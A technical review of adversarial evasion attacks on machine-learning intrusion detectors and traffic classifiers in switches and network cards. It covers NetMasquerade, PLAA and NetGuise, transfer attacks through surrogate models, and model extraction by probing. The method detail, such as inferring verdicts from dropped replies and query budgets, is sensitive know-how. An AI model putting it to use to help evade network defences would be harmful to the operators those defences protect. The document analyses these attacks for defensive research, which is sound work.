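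The attack, NetMasquerade, uses two neural networks. Liu and colleagues trained the larger one to fill in plausible values for hidden packet sizes and gaps between packets, using more than a million ordinary flows from a public archive. The smaller network learns by trial and error where to alter a malicious flow. At each step, it picks either a gap to change or a place to insert a dummy packet, and the larger network supplies values typical of benign traffic. The original packets keep their sizes and payloads, so NetMasquerade avoids the padding problem.

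The smaller network's reward at each step is

(change in the share of the flow's real packets that get through) − β,

plus a term that can penalise changes that weaken the attack, for example by slowing a flood. The constant β, between 0.01 and 0.1, is a charge for each change. At the highest value, ten changes cost as much as the attacker gains by getting an entire blocked flow through, so the network learns to make few. Liu and colleagues also capped the number at ten.

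NetMasquerade was tested on six detectors with 12 kinds of malicious traffic, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and encrypted web attacks. On average, 96.65% of the malicious flows evaded detection. The two floods used almost the same bandwidth after being altered, so the changes had not weakened them much.

Two of the six detectors were designed for programmable switches. FlowLens collects packet statistics in the data plane and classifies flows with a random forest in the control plane. NetBeacon runs decision trees in the data plane. The table shows the share of malicious flows each missed, with the same number of changes in every row.

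| Changes to the traffic | FlowLens | NetBeacon |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to gaps | 18.0% | 19.4% |
| Random changes to gaps and extra packets | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| NetMasquerade | 97.2% | 98.1% |

These shares include flows that the detectors would have missed anyway, but both detectors did well on unaltered traffic, so those flows explain little of the result. In the second row, an attacker who learned nothing about the detector and made random changes still got roughly half of the flows past FlowLens.

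Of these attacks, this one comes closest to targeting a classifier in network hardware, but Liu and colleagues tested it on a server with an ordinary network card. They rebuilt NetBeacon's features from its published description and classified them with XGBoost, a standard program for decision trees. On a real switch, coarser numbers and flows that share counters might help or hinder the attack. Both targets also use trees, which may fail on different inputs from a BNN. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Fu and others as showing that random noise is enough to evade N3IC's BNNs, but they give no figures.

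### What a dropped packet tells the sender

NetMasquerade learns the detector's verdicts by sending probes with the same sizes and timing as the planned attack but with harmless content. The probes get the same verdict as the attack would because the detector ignores payloads. If the destination answers, the probe got through. If no answer arrives before a time limit, the attacker assumes that the detector blocked the probe.

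Errors in this feedback usually make a probe that passed seem blocked, because a lost packet looks like a blocked one. Repeating a probe corrects many of these errors. If 5% of the probes that pass go unanswered by chance, two in a row will go unanswered only 0.25% of the time. A defender could also send misleading answers, and a device that slows traffic without dropping it gives a less clear signal.

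Liu and colleagues tested noisy feedback on two of the software detectors. When 5% of the verdicts were wrong, the success rate fell by about six percentage points on average. With 30% wrong, it fell further but did not collapse.

The attack also needs relatively few probes. Against NetBeacon, it reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. Learning usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 probes. For comparison, a single data-centre server handles around 500 flows a second. Liu and colleagues say this many probes would also stay below the thresholds at which common detection products report a scan. Repeated attempts are therefore less likely to set off other alarms, a risk Apruzzese and colleagues raise, although an operator could lower those thresholds.

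The learning took about an hour on Liu and colleagues' equipment, after 75 hours of preparation that needs no contact with the target. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, the defender retrained once a day, so an attacker who needs an hour could learn the current model and use the result before the next retraining. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the detector stays the same during learning. They suggest that defenders vary the model at random, so that an attacker must fool many versions at once.

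How well this feedback works depends on when the switch classifies the flow. Qin and colleagues' header model labels the first packet of a flow, so the sender can already learn the result from a reply to the request that opens a connection. If a classifier waits for ten packets, the same reply shows only that the switch had not yet classified the flow. The sender has to keep the connection going past the tenth packet and see whether the replies stop, which makes each probe slower and requires a destination that keeps answering.

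### When the attack needs more than a verdict

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a method that rebuilds a malicious flow one packet at a time. For each packet, a neural network chooses how much to lengthen the header and payload, which flags to add and how long to wait before sending. The reward rises as the detector becomes more confident that the flow is benign, and falls if the sending rate drifts from that of the original attack.

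After about 4,000 rounds of training, PLAA disguised an average of 92.8% of the flows that the detectors had previously caught. The lowest figure, 87.4%, was for an attack that ties up a server by sending very slowly. The disguise made packets longer, which raises the sending rate and so interferes with this attack.

These results are weaker evidence about what an outside sender can do than NetMasquerade's are. You et al. state that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses, but PLAA's network takes those features as input during training. The reward also requires the detector's probability for each label after every packet. An outside sender can't get either from an inline device, so the attacker would first have to build a surrogate model and hope that the results transfer.

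In their study, You and colleagues kept the original content and flags in every packet, which makes it more likely that the altered traffic could exist. But they don't report testing whether it still harmed a victim. For password-guessing attacks, which depend on speed, the sending rate changed by an average of 40 to 76%, depending on the detector. They also left out fast denial-of-service attacks, arguing that these don't need to evade detection.

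They admit in their conclusion that the evaluation was "heavily reliant on datasets" and say they plan to move to real malicious traffic. The six target models were two neural networks and four simpler classifiers, with 41 or 76 input features each. All were general-purpose models, not designed for a switch or a network card.

### Why early verdicts matter

A switch has little memory for tracking flows, so its classifiers often label them early. *pForest* (2019), a system that runs random forests on programmable switches, classifies flows after their first few packets and is about as accurate as a software version. Singh and colleagues describe intrusion detectors that read the features of individual packets in the switch's pipeline.

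If the classifier decides early in a connection, the attacker has fewer packets to shape. Many of these are also hard to change, because a connection starts with a fixed setup exchange, often followed by another that arranges encryption. But the classifier also has fewer packets to judge by, so each one affects the result more. Suppose it uses the mean packet size, and an attack sends packets of 100 bytes. If it decides after ten packets and one of them is a 1,500-byte dummy, the mean is 240 bytes instead of 100. If it decides after 1,000 packets, the same dummy raises the mean only to 101.4 bytes. In the ten-packet case, the dummy also leaves the classifier with only nine real packets to examine.

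The attacker may also be able to stop disguising the traffic after the first classification if the switch reuses that label for the rest of the flow, as in Qin and colleagues' design.

*NETGUISE* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies attacks on classifiers that decide within the first 30 packets. The attacker tries to get past a censor by making a blocked application look like a particular allowed one. NetGuise only pads and delays packets, and can't add, remove, split or reorder them.

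For each packet, a neural network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the padding is

output × min(largest allowed size − packet size, remaining budget).

Suppose a packet has 400 bytes, the largest allowed size is 1,500 bytes, and the attacker has 600 bytes of padding left. With an output of 0.5, NetGuise adds 300 bytes, leaving 300 for later packets. It sets delays similarly. By default, the attacker may send up to 30% more data and take up to 50% longer.

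The four targets ranged from a simple statistical classifier to a transformer. Wu and colleagues mention programmable switches as one reason for early decisions, but they don't describe any of the targets as a switch design. NetGuise learns on surrogate models beforehand and sends the target no queries.

With all 30 packets available in advance, NetGuise got 82.0% of flows in a VPN traffic dataset labelled as the chosen application, and 81.8% in a mobile traffic dataset. When it had to process each packet before the next was available, those figures fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Counting any wrong label, the figures were higher, at 56.3% and 41.9%, but an attacker who wants the label "benign" gains nothing if the detector picks the wrong kind of attack.

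Someone launching a prepared attack falls between these two cases, because they know their own packets in advance but not the victim's replies. Wu and colleagues assume that NetGuise has a cooperating relay beyond the censor to shape the traffic coming back. A lone attacker has no such partner on the victim's side, so the 82% is best read as an upper limit.

An older method deals with unknown packets by finding one fixed change that fools the classifier on most flows. In *Adversarial Network Traffic*, Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili (2020) injected such changes into live traffic without first holding it back, and report that small amounts greatly reduced the performance of deep-learning classifiers. BAP, which also uses changes prepared in advance, did less well in Wu and colleagues' packet-by-packet test, with a 15.5% success rate on the VPN traffic.

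Wu and colleagues also tested whether the altered flows still evade the censor after transmission. They replayed 200 of them through a network emulated in software, captured the packets where the censor would see them, and still measured a success rate of 80.1%. The rate fell by about three percentage points for flows that relied mainly on timing and about 1.5 for those that relied mainly on size, because the emulated network shifted packets by around two milliseconds. A longer path across the Internet would disturb the timing more.

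Shortening the window did not clearly protect the classifier. In the packet-by-packet test on VPN traffic, NetGuise succeeded on 25 to 38% of flows whether the classifier decided after five packets, 30 or somewhere in between. Lengthening the window beyond 30 packets helped a great deal. The table shows results on the VPN traffic for an attacker who knew the first 30 packets in advance, with F1 scores measured on unaltered traffic.

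| What the classifier reads | F1 score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2 | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets | 98.8 | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets | 97.7 | 26.1% |
| Only directions and gaps | 62.1 | 42.3% |
| Only directions | 41.5 | 2.7% |

Leaving out the features that an attacker can change made the classifier too inaccurate to be much use. Longer windows seem to be a much better trade-off, but the test favored the defender. NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets, so the classifier could detect it from the rest of the flow. An attacker who knew about the longer window could shape more packets, though this would add more data and delay.

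Retraining the classifier on disguised flows also lowered NetGuise's success rate, from 82.4% to 43.5% after four rounds in which both sides retrained. Each round lowered it by less than the one before.

If a switch waits longer to classify a flow, it has to keep the flow's counters for longer, so its memory fills up sooner. An attack that needs only a few packets is also over before the verdict, so early verdicts make the most sense for short attacks. For a flood or a long-running botnet connection, the switch could give a provisional verdict early and check the flow again later, which would force the attacker to keep disguising the traffic.

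## Whether an attack built on a copy works on the switch

An exact search can find the best evasion against a network small enough for a switch, but only if the attacker has the weights, which a stranger on the Internet rarely has. Attackers without the weights usually attack a surrogate network instead, so much of the danger depends on how often adversarial examples that fool the surrogate also fool the network on the switch.

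An attacker can train the surrogate on public datasets of labelled traffic, which requires no contact with the target. Making a closer copy usually requires model extraction, which means sending the target many inputs, recording its outputs and training the surrogate to reproduce them. This works only if the attacker can observe the outputs, for example by checking which packets get through.

An attack built on a partly wrong copy can succeed or fail, as the eight-input neuron from the earlier examples shows. Its weights are 11010110. The input 10110010 matches them at positions 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and flipping any two of those bits turns the neuron off. Suppose the copy's weights are 11010011, which are wrong at positions 6 and 8. The input matches the copy at positions 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the attacker flips two of those bits. Six of the ten possible pairs also turn off the real neuron. The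 four pairs that include position 6 fail, because flipping that bit adds a match in the real neuron and cancels out the other flip. Flipping any four of the five bits turns off the real neuron.

A bigger change to the input can make up for a poor copy. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) measured this on image classifiers, where the copy and the target had the same design but started training from different random weights. When the Carlini-Wagner attack stopped at the smallest change that fooled the copy, 3.9% of its adversarial examples also fooled the target. When it continued until the copy was confidently wrong, 82.9% did, but the changes were more than five times as large.

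### Early tests on low-precision networks

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks of different precision. They trained classifiers for small photographs and house numbers at full precision and with 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits per weight and activation. Transfer was worst when the source or the target was fully binary. For the photograph classifiers, 31% of the fast gradient examples that fooled the full-precision network also fooled all four of the others, while only 9% of those that fooled the binary network did. This measure is strict because an example counts as a failure if even one of the four networks classifies it correctly.

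Bernhard and colleagues give two explanations. One is quantization shift, in which the network rounds the original and changed values to the same result, so the change disappears inside the network. The other is gradient misalignment, which they measured using the cosine similarity between two networks' gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was close to 0 between networks of different precision, and closest to 0 when one of them was fully binary.

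In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested networks for microcontrollers, the small processors in household and industrial devices. They made adversarial examples on full-precision networks and ran them on 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same networks. The table shows how much accuracy was left on CIFAR-10. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer.

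| Attack on the full-precision network | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, limiting the total change | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, limiting the largest single change | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

Costa and Pinto conclude that attacks generally transfer poorly to low-precision networks. The table supports this for the first three attacks, but the last two transferred almost completely, and an attacker can choose the attack that works.

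The size of the changes explains part of the difference. DeepFool's typical change, spread over the 3,072 numbers in an image, is a little over a third of an 8-bit pixel step, so rounding the image to 8 bits removes much of it. AutoAttack's is about four fifths of a step, which rounds up to a whole one. The Boundary attack's changes were slightly larger than AutoAttack's but transferred badly, probably because it stops right where the network's answer changes, so a small difference between the networks can undo the attack.

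Costa and Pinto also blame misaligned gradients for poor transfer. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the full-precision and low-precision networks was 0.00 (at right angles) on CIFAR-10 and a person-detection task, and 0.99 (nearly aligned) on recognising diseases of coffee plants. But this similarity predicts transfer badly. AutoAttack transferred almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, while on the coffee task DeepFool left the 8-bit network with 40.6% accuracy, compared with 2.3% for the full-precision network.

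Ravikumar and colleagues found that coarse inputs gave the clearest protection. When they rounded images to one or two bits per colour channel, far fewer adversarial examples transferred. Examples made on a network with 2-bit inputs fooled other networks much more often than examples made on those networks fooled it. The effect of coarse weights and activations depended on the dataset and the network's design.

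Single-bit inputs don't by themselves give a BNN in a switch this protection. The 16 bits of a packet's length together encode the exact length, so nothing is rounded. The sender can also change the length only by whole bytes, so no change is too small to survive, unlike DeepFool's changes.

### Copies trained on the target's answers

In the tests by Costa and Pinto, the surrogate was the very network from which they had made the low-precision target. A remote attacker wouldn't have that. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, started from less, and many of their adversarial examples still transferred. Their targets were 8-bit image classifiers for microcontrollers, and their attack had three steps:

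1. They sent the target 50,000 images and recorded only the label it gave each one.
2. They trained a full-precision surrogate on those images and labels, starting from a network already trained on other photographs.
3. They ran gradient attacks on the surrogate and sent the resulting images to the target.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the target on 82.7 to 83.8% of images, which was enough for the attack to work. The table gives the targets' accuracy before and after the attack.

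| Task | Attack on the surrogate | 8-bit target | Full-precision target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Projected gradient descent | 85.3% → 38.0% | 84.8% → 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Fast gradient | 85.3% → 50.0% | 84.8% → 51.1% |
| Is a person present? | Projected gradient descent | 86.1% → 75.7% | 86.5% → 74.4% |
| Is a person present? | Fast gradient | 86.1% → 73.4% | 86.5% → 75.5% |

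The 8-bit targets were about as vulnerable as the full-precision ones, so these figures don't support Huckelberry and colleagues' description of the attack's effectiveness as specific to low-precision hardware. Precision does affect how well the competing attacks do, because gradient masking weakens some attacks that query an 8-bit network directly. Attacking a full-precision surrogate avoids this masking. In Costa and Pinto's results, the Square attack left an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy when it attacked that network directly, but with only 29.9% when the examples were generated on the full-precision version and transferred.

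The attacker needs to make the 50,000 queries only once. For CIFAR-10 they would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the device, and the attacker could then make any number of adversarial examples. Direct attacks that use only labels reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy even more, but they need thousands of queries for each image.

Huckelberry and colleagues assume an attacker with physical access to the device, who bypasses its camera and feeds images straight into the hardware. They also drew their queries from the dataset that the target's makers had used for training. An attacker targeting a switch wouldn't need physical access, because anyone can send it packets, but would have a harder time finding suitable queries.

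The person-detection result is more relevant to traffic, since many traffic detectors also choose between two labels. In that test, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by only 10 to 13 percentage points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the surrogate learns less about the target from two-class answers. They also point out that an adversarial example can be assigned to only one wrong class.

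### What the copy should match

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, offer the best explanation for the conflicting results. They varied both the precision and the design of the networks, using two sizes of ResNet, a common image network. The table shows how often adversarial examples made on each surrogate fooled each target.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18, 32-bit | ResNet-18, 2-bit | ResNet-34, 32-bit | ResNet-34, 2-bit |
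|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 89.7% | 80.6% | 100% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9% | 95.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

When the surrogate and the target have the same design, a difference in precision reduces transfer, as Bernhard and colleagues had found. But a remote attacker usually doesn't know the design, and in that case a 2-bit surrogate mostly did better than a 32-bit one, even against some full-precision targets. Even the lowest success rate in the table is 76.7%, partly because these attacks could change each pixel by twice as much as those of Huckelberry and colleagues.

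Yang and colleagues then trained a surrogate for transfer. They trained a 2-bit network a little further while switching its activations between rounded and unrounded values. They also switched them while computing the attack, so the adversarial examples had to work at both precisions. Against two 1-bit CIFAR-10 networks with different designs from the surrogate's, this raised the success rate from about 47% to 74%. With a larger surrogate, the rate rose from about 35% to between 77 and 80%. Of the image results, these are the closest to an attack on a BNN whose design the attacker doesn't know, so it is hard to argue that binary precision alone blocks transfer.

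Matching the surrogate's precision to the target's can help even when the target is binary. Li, Wang and Xin (2020), in *An Integrated Approach to Produce Robust Deep Neural Network Models*, attacked image networks with binary weights and found that adversarial examples transferred better from another binary network than from a full-precision one. One target kept 55.2% accuracy against fast gradient examples from a binary surrogate and 62.9% against those from its own full-precision version. In their other comparisons with the full-precision version, the gap was only one to three points. These networks had non-binary activations and were trained to resist attacks, so the size of the effect could be quite different on an ordinary BNN.

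This doesn't necessarily contradict Bernhard and colleagues, who found that fully binary networks were the worst sources. They transferred examples from a binary network to higher-precision networks, while Li and colleagues transferred them between binary networks. Binary activations also make the gradient much less useful than binary weights alone do. Bernhard and colleagues warned that a well-informed attacker could build a low-precision surrogate.

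### Transfer tests on traffic

All of these results come from image classification. Researchers have tested transfer on traffic data more recently, but none of the tests below used a binary network.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) ran eight attacks on a neural surrogate and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a range of other detectors. On average, 41% of the examples passed as normal traffic. A group of models trained on adversarial examples let only 3% through, though all the examples came from that one surrogate. Alatawi edited flow records rather than packets, so some examples may describe flows that nobody could send.

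The surrogate doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks built on three kinds of surrogate against large language models that classify traffic. Attacks built on logistic regression, a simple linear model, succeeded 50.5% of the time, and those built on a set of decision trees 50.1%. But on one of the five datasets, the success rate was only 29 to 40%. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports that a single fixed change, which the attacker can prepare in advance, also transfers between intrusion detectors of different designs.

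A test on sensor data suggests that the size of the change to the input matters outside image classification too. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues used a small surrogate neural network to attack anomaly detectors for electric-vehicle chargers. A random forest's detection rate fell from 91% to 83% with fairly small changes, and to 68% when the limit on the size of the changes was nearly three times as high.

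The strongest evidence on traffic comes from NetGuise, because it pads and delays packets rather than editing features directly. Wu and colleagues trained it only on surrogates, so its 82% success rate with all 30 packets known in advance is a transfer result. When the training data also excluded traffic from the target's network, 48% of flows got the label the attacker wanted, and just over 63% got some wrong label. Public traffic data may therefore be enough to build a useful surrogate, but a mismatch between networks makes the attack much less successful.

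By contrast, the retraining experiment by elShehaby and Matrawy shows that a close copy doesn't guarantee transfer. Adversarial examples made on the previous day's version of a detector did far less damage than those made with the current version's own gradients, even though the two versions had the same design and much of the same training data.

### From these tests to a BNN in a switch

An attack built on a copy would work on the switch only if the copy took the same input as the target. This is easy to arrange for Qin and colleagues' header model, which uses six standard header fields. It is harder for N3IC, because the attacker would have to guess the features and their units. For example, a gap of 3 milliseconds is 11 in binary, but the same gap in microseconds is 3,000, or 101110111000. A copy that used the wrong units would therefore learn about different bits.

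If the switch drops what it labels malicious, the attacker can extract a copy of the model. The 50,000 queries amount to only 100 seconds of ordinary traffic at the 500 flows a second that Liu and colleagues give for a data-centre server, although the attacker would want to spread them out and repeat some to correct for lost packets. The model is also tiny. Siracusano and Bifulco's example has 4,096 binary weights. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so determining them all would take at least about 4,000 answers.

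An attacker who can see the model's decisions may not need a copy. A lone sender controls about 27 bits of the header model's input. If one in a hundred settings of those bits gets past the model, random guessing will find one after about a hundred attempts on average. A copy is much more useful against a device like N3IC's anomaly detector, which only flags flows, so the sender can't see its decisions. The attacker then has to rely on public data, and a mismatch like the one in Wu and colleagues' test is likely.

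The attacker would probably want binary surrogates. BNNs of this size take little compute to train, so an attacker could train dozens on public data and use an exact search to look for one set of changes that fools them all. None of the studies above tried this. The surrogates would go out of date whenever the operator retrained the model. Huckelberry and colleagues stress that many small devices are difficult or impossible to update, but a switch's controller can write new weights at any time.

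The biggest obstacle may be that a sender controls so little of the input. In the image tests, the attacker could change every pixel, and larger changes transferred better. A sender who can set only 27 bits may find a combination that barely fools the surrogate and have no more bits to flip to make the attack more likely to work on the switch. In the eight-input example, an attacker who controls only positions 6 and 7 can turn off the surrogate by flipping both, but the real neuron's count stays at five, so its output doesn't change.

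## What tests on classifiers in network hardware have found

Only a few researchers have attacked classifiers meant for the data plane. Their results range from near-total failure of the classifier to almost no effect, partly because the tests differ so much. The models ran on different kinds of device, and only some of them were neural networks. In some tests the attack consisted of packets, while in others the researchers edited the data directly.

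### Decision trees and linear models

In 2024, researchers published a P4 framework for attacking and defending machine-learning models in switches. They identified the features that mattered most to a model and generated changes to them. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to as little as 50.14% on CICIDS, and from 93.7% to 65.1% on USB-IDS, another public dataset of attack traffic.

The team's defence, which also runs in the data plane, raised these shares by 17% and 12%. Under attack, the models were then right about 67% and 77% of the time if those gains are in percentage points, or 59% and 73% if they are relative. In either case, the defence recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

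The models were probably not neural networks. The team cites standard works on logistic regression, Bayesian classifiers, decision trees and random forests, but none on a neural network method. Da Silva and Bonfim list the framework as deep learning in a comparison in *Abordagem Integrada de Deep Learning e P4 para Detecção e Mitigação*, but this looks like a mistake.

Ganesan and Sarac (2025) report a much better result in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection using Ensemble Classifiers in P4 Data Plane*. Their classifiers kept 97 to 99% accuracy under every attack they considered. The classifiers were decision trees and logistic regression, again not neural networks, and they ran on software switches, which don't have a hardware pipeline's tight limits on stages and memory.

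The defence is an ensemble, a group of classifiers that each use a reduced set of features. The hope is that a change to any one feature won't fool them all. An earlier version from 2021, by Ganesan and Sarac, in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning based NIDS Systems in SDN*, shows how they choose the features:

1. They train four kinds of classifier on all 12 features: a support vector machine, logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest.
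2. They shuffle the values of one feature across the dataset and measure how far each classifier's score falls. A large fall means that the classifier relies on that feature.
3. They rank the features for each classifier and add up the ranks. Bytes per second came first, fourth, second and first, for a total of 8, which made it the most important feature overall.
4. They remove the most important features one after another and train new classifiers on what is left.
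5. They keep the classifiers that do well both with and without attacks.

Removing the most important features can make sense because an attacker is most likely to change them, and the remaining features often carry enough of the same information.

The 2021 attacks consisted of packets, although only in an emulated network. A tool called Hydra generated SYN floods and altered their packet rate, payload size and whether each flow had a partner in the opposite direction, for a total of seven variants. The table shows accuracy when Hydra changed only the packet rate.

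| Features left | Random forest | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45.1% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| 11 | 44.9% | 91.3% | 99.2% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 45.1% | 94.9% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| 9 | 45.1% | 94.7% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 95.8% | 42.3% | 41.1% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 41.1% | 42.2% | 41.0% |

Resistance did not change steadily as the classifiers lost features. The forest became almost perfect once it lost a fourth feature, bytes per packet. Logistic regression held up well until it lost a fifth, the number of packets from the source, and then collapsed. The support vector machine resisted this attack only with 11 features. These jumps suggest that a classifier's resistance depends on where its decision boundary happens to fall relative to one particular attack, so a slightly different attack might reverse their ranking.

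The neural network did worst. With all 12 features, it was the only model that all seven attacks fooled, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to between 26% and 41%. With seven or eight features, its accuracy recovered against four of the attacks but not the other three. None of the neural networks with a reduced feature ranking were in the two-model ensemble that scored best. The neural network was an ordinary software model, not a BNN.

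That ensemble consists of the random forests with eight and seven features. For each flow, the system picks one of them at random and uses its output. The ensemble's accuracy was above 99.99% under every attack, but each forest already scored that well alone. Picking between them at random can only give the average of their accuracies. A second ensemble of six models scored between 97.4% and 98.4% under attack.

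These scores overstate how well the defence works, because Ganesan and Sarac chose the classifiers for doing well against the seven attacks and then tested them on the same seven. They also didn't test an attacker who knew about the feature selection. The defence relies on keeping secret which classifier is in use at any moment, but both forests use the packet rate and the pairing of flows, which a sender can influence. An informed attacker could therefore look for other values of these that fool both.

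Choosing a model at random also gives limited protection if one model in the ensemble is weak. If an attack fools one model in six and the system picks a new model at random for each flow, an attacker who sends ten flows has an 84% chance of getting at least one through. One flow may be enough for a break-in, but a flooding attack would lose most of its traffic.

### Neural networks stored as tables

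The test closest to this report's question is in *Assessing the Robustness of In-Switch Neural Networks Against Adversarial DDoS Attacks* (Andriolli, 2025), which applied white-box and black-box attacks to neural networks distilled into lookup tables for a switch. Andriolli reports "increased resilience", but the two-sentence abstract includes no accuracy figures, attack names or baseline for comparison.

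Whether Andriolli's tables are more robust depends on which network they are compared with. If they copy a quantized network exactly, as those of Paolini and colleagues do, they can't be more robust than that network. They could still be more robust than a full-precision network, but that would be due to the coarser inputs.

The gain could also come from the way the attack handles rounding. Suppose a packet has a time-to-live of 64, and an attack on the full-precision network lowers it to 63.6. The table takes only whole numbers, so the value rounds back to 64 and the attack fails. But a real packet can't have a time-to-live of 63.6, so a sensible attacker would try 63, and the table might well label that packet benign.

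The term "white-box" is also ambiguous for a table. Coutinho and colleagues point out that their own lookup-based networks have no gradient for the usual white-box attacks to follow, so they also trained a smooth surrogate and attacked that. An attacker who has the tables would do better to search them directly, and a table that resists a gradient attack on its parent network may not resist such a search. It is hard to give Andriolli's result much weight without knowing which attack was used.

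### A neural network on a network card

*Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (Lin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a neural network on network hardware. The paper's system, Nepco, runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 SmartNIC. It uses a convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a flow's first five packets, with the address fields set to zero so that the model can't memorise addresses.

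Unlike a BNN in a switch pipeline, Nepco runs on the card's general-purpose processor cores. Its model takes up 40.5 megabytes, more than 30,000 times as much as N3IC's smallest anomaly detector. It classifies a flow about 2.3 milliseconds after the fifth packet arrives. The card's faster hardware then keeps the flow's later packets from reaching the processor cores, so an attacker needs to disguise only the first five packets.

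Lin and colleagues suspected that Nepco might be fragile because it detects short patterns in the bytes, so changing a few bytes could make it misclassify traffic. They compared it with three Transformers, larger networks that relate every part of the input to every other part. The test data was traffic from electric-vehicle charging stations. In one test, they replaced a random 5% of the input bytes with random values. In the other, they used gradients to find the 5% of bytes that most influenced the model and scrambled those.

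The table gives the results in macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the kinds of traffic. The last two columns show the results with the important bytes scrambled.

| Model | Loss, random bytes | Loss, important bytes | Macro F1 | Macro F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepco | 5.6% | 49.7% | 0.445 | 0.845 |
| TrafficFormer | 8.0% | 53.2% | 0.419 | 0.908 |
| TraGe | 5.5% | 54.2% | 0.402 | 0.899 |
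| ET-BERT | 2.1% | 54.0% | 0.406 | 0.892 |

Nepco was no more fragile than the Transformers, but changing an adversarially chosen 5% of bytes cut all four models' scores by about half. Changing 5% of bytes at random lowered the scores far less, so a test with random noise alone would not have revealed this weakness.

The researchers scrambled bytes in the dataset and did not send altered packets. Some of those bytes may belong to fields that a packet needs in order to arrive, or to data that the victim must be able to read, so the test gives the attacker too much freedom. But the new values were random. A real white-box attacker would choose the values as well as the positions and could probably do more damage with the same number of bytes.

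Retraining on scrambled traffic brought Nepco's score back up to 0.845, and all four models stayed above 0.84 at every share of scrambled bytes that Lin and colleagues tried. However, the scores on clean traffic cast doubt on how strong this defence is. The reported losses imply that the three Transformers scored between 0.88 and 0.89 on clean traffic before the attack, and after retraining all three scored slightly higher than that on scrambled traffic.

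An attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate, but the scrambling may have done so by giving away the label. Lin and colleagues found that the important header fields differ between kinds of traffic, so a retrained model could learn to associate noise in a certain place with a certain kind of traffic. An attacker wouldn't leave such a clue, and would look for the bytes that matter to the retrained model instead of the old one. The 0.84 therefore measures resistance to one kind of noise, and the model may do much worse against an attacker who adapts to the retraining.

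### A neural network beside a software switch

Da Silva and Bonfim's system protects household and industrial devices. A P4 software switch on a small, cheap Raspberry Pi computer extracts header fields and passes them to a neural network in a separate program. When the neural network labels traffic malicious, a controller adds a rule to the switch to drop that traffic.

This arrangement is much slower than a network inside the pipeline. The fastest of the three models, a convolutional network, took 3.66 milliseconds per packet, or about 270 packets a second. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, are recurrent networks, which take their input as a sequence. They processed only five to seven packets a second.

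All three were very accurate until the researchers attacked them. The GAN in the table is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one of which learns to generate samples that fool the other.

| Condition | Convolutional | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Fast gradient | 61.6% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 60.2% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
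| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| GAN | 51.1% | 57.1% | 53.4% |
| No attack, after retraining | 98.6% | 98.4% | 97.2% |

The models' ranking by robustness depends on the attack. The convolutional network was the least robust against the two gradient methods but the most robust against Carlini-Wagner, so testing only one of these attacks would have led to the wrong conclusion about which design to use.

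da Silva and Bonfim present retraining on adversarial examples as an effective remedy, but the last row doesn't support that. As they acknowledge themselves, these are scores on unaltered data. They show that retraining did little harm to ordinary accuracy, and leave open whether the retrained models resist any attack at all.

The attacks were probably also run on a different version of the models from the one on the Raspberry Pi. Compressing the models for the device lowered their accuracy by three to five percentage points. The convolutional network scored 95.6% there, but the attack figures start from 99.9%, the score before compression. Compression changes how a network rounds its numbers, so it could also change the effect of an attack.

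### What no test covers

No published test appears to have attacked a binary neural network on a hardware switch with packets sent across a network. The attacks on Cerberus used a real Tofino switch, but Cerberus has no neural network. NetMasquerade used real packets to attack classifiers designed for switches, but those classifiers were tree-based models running on a server. The only evidence on N3IC's binary networks is a remark by Liu and colleagues that earlier researchers evaded them with random noise.

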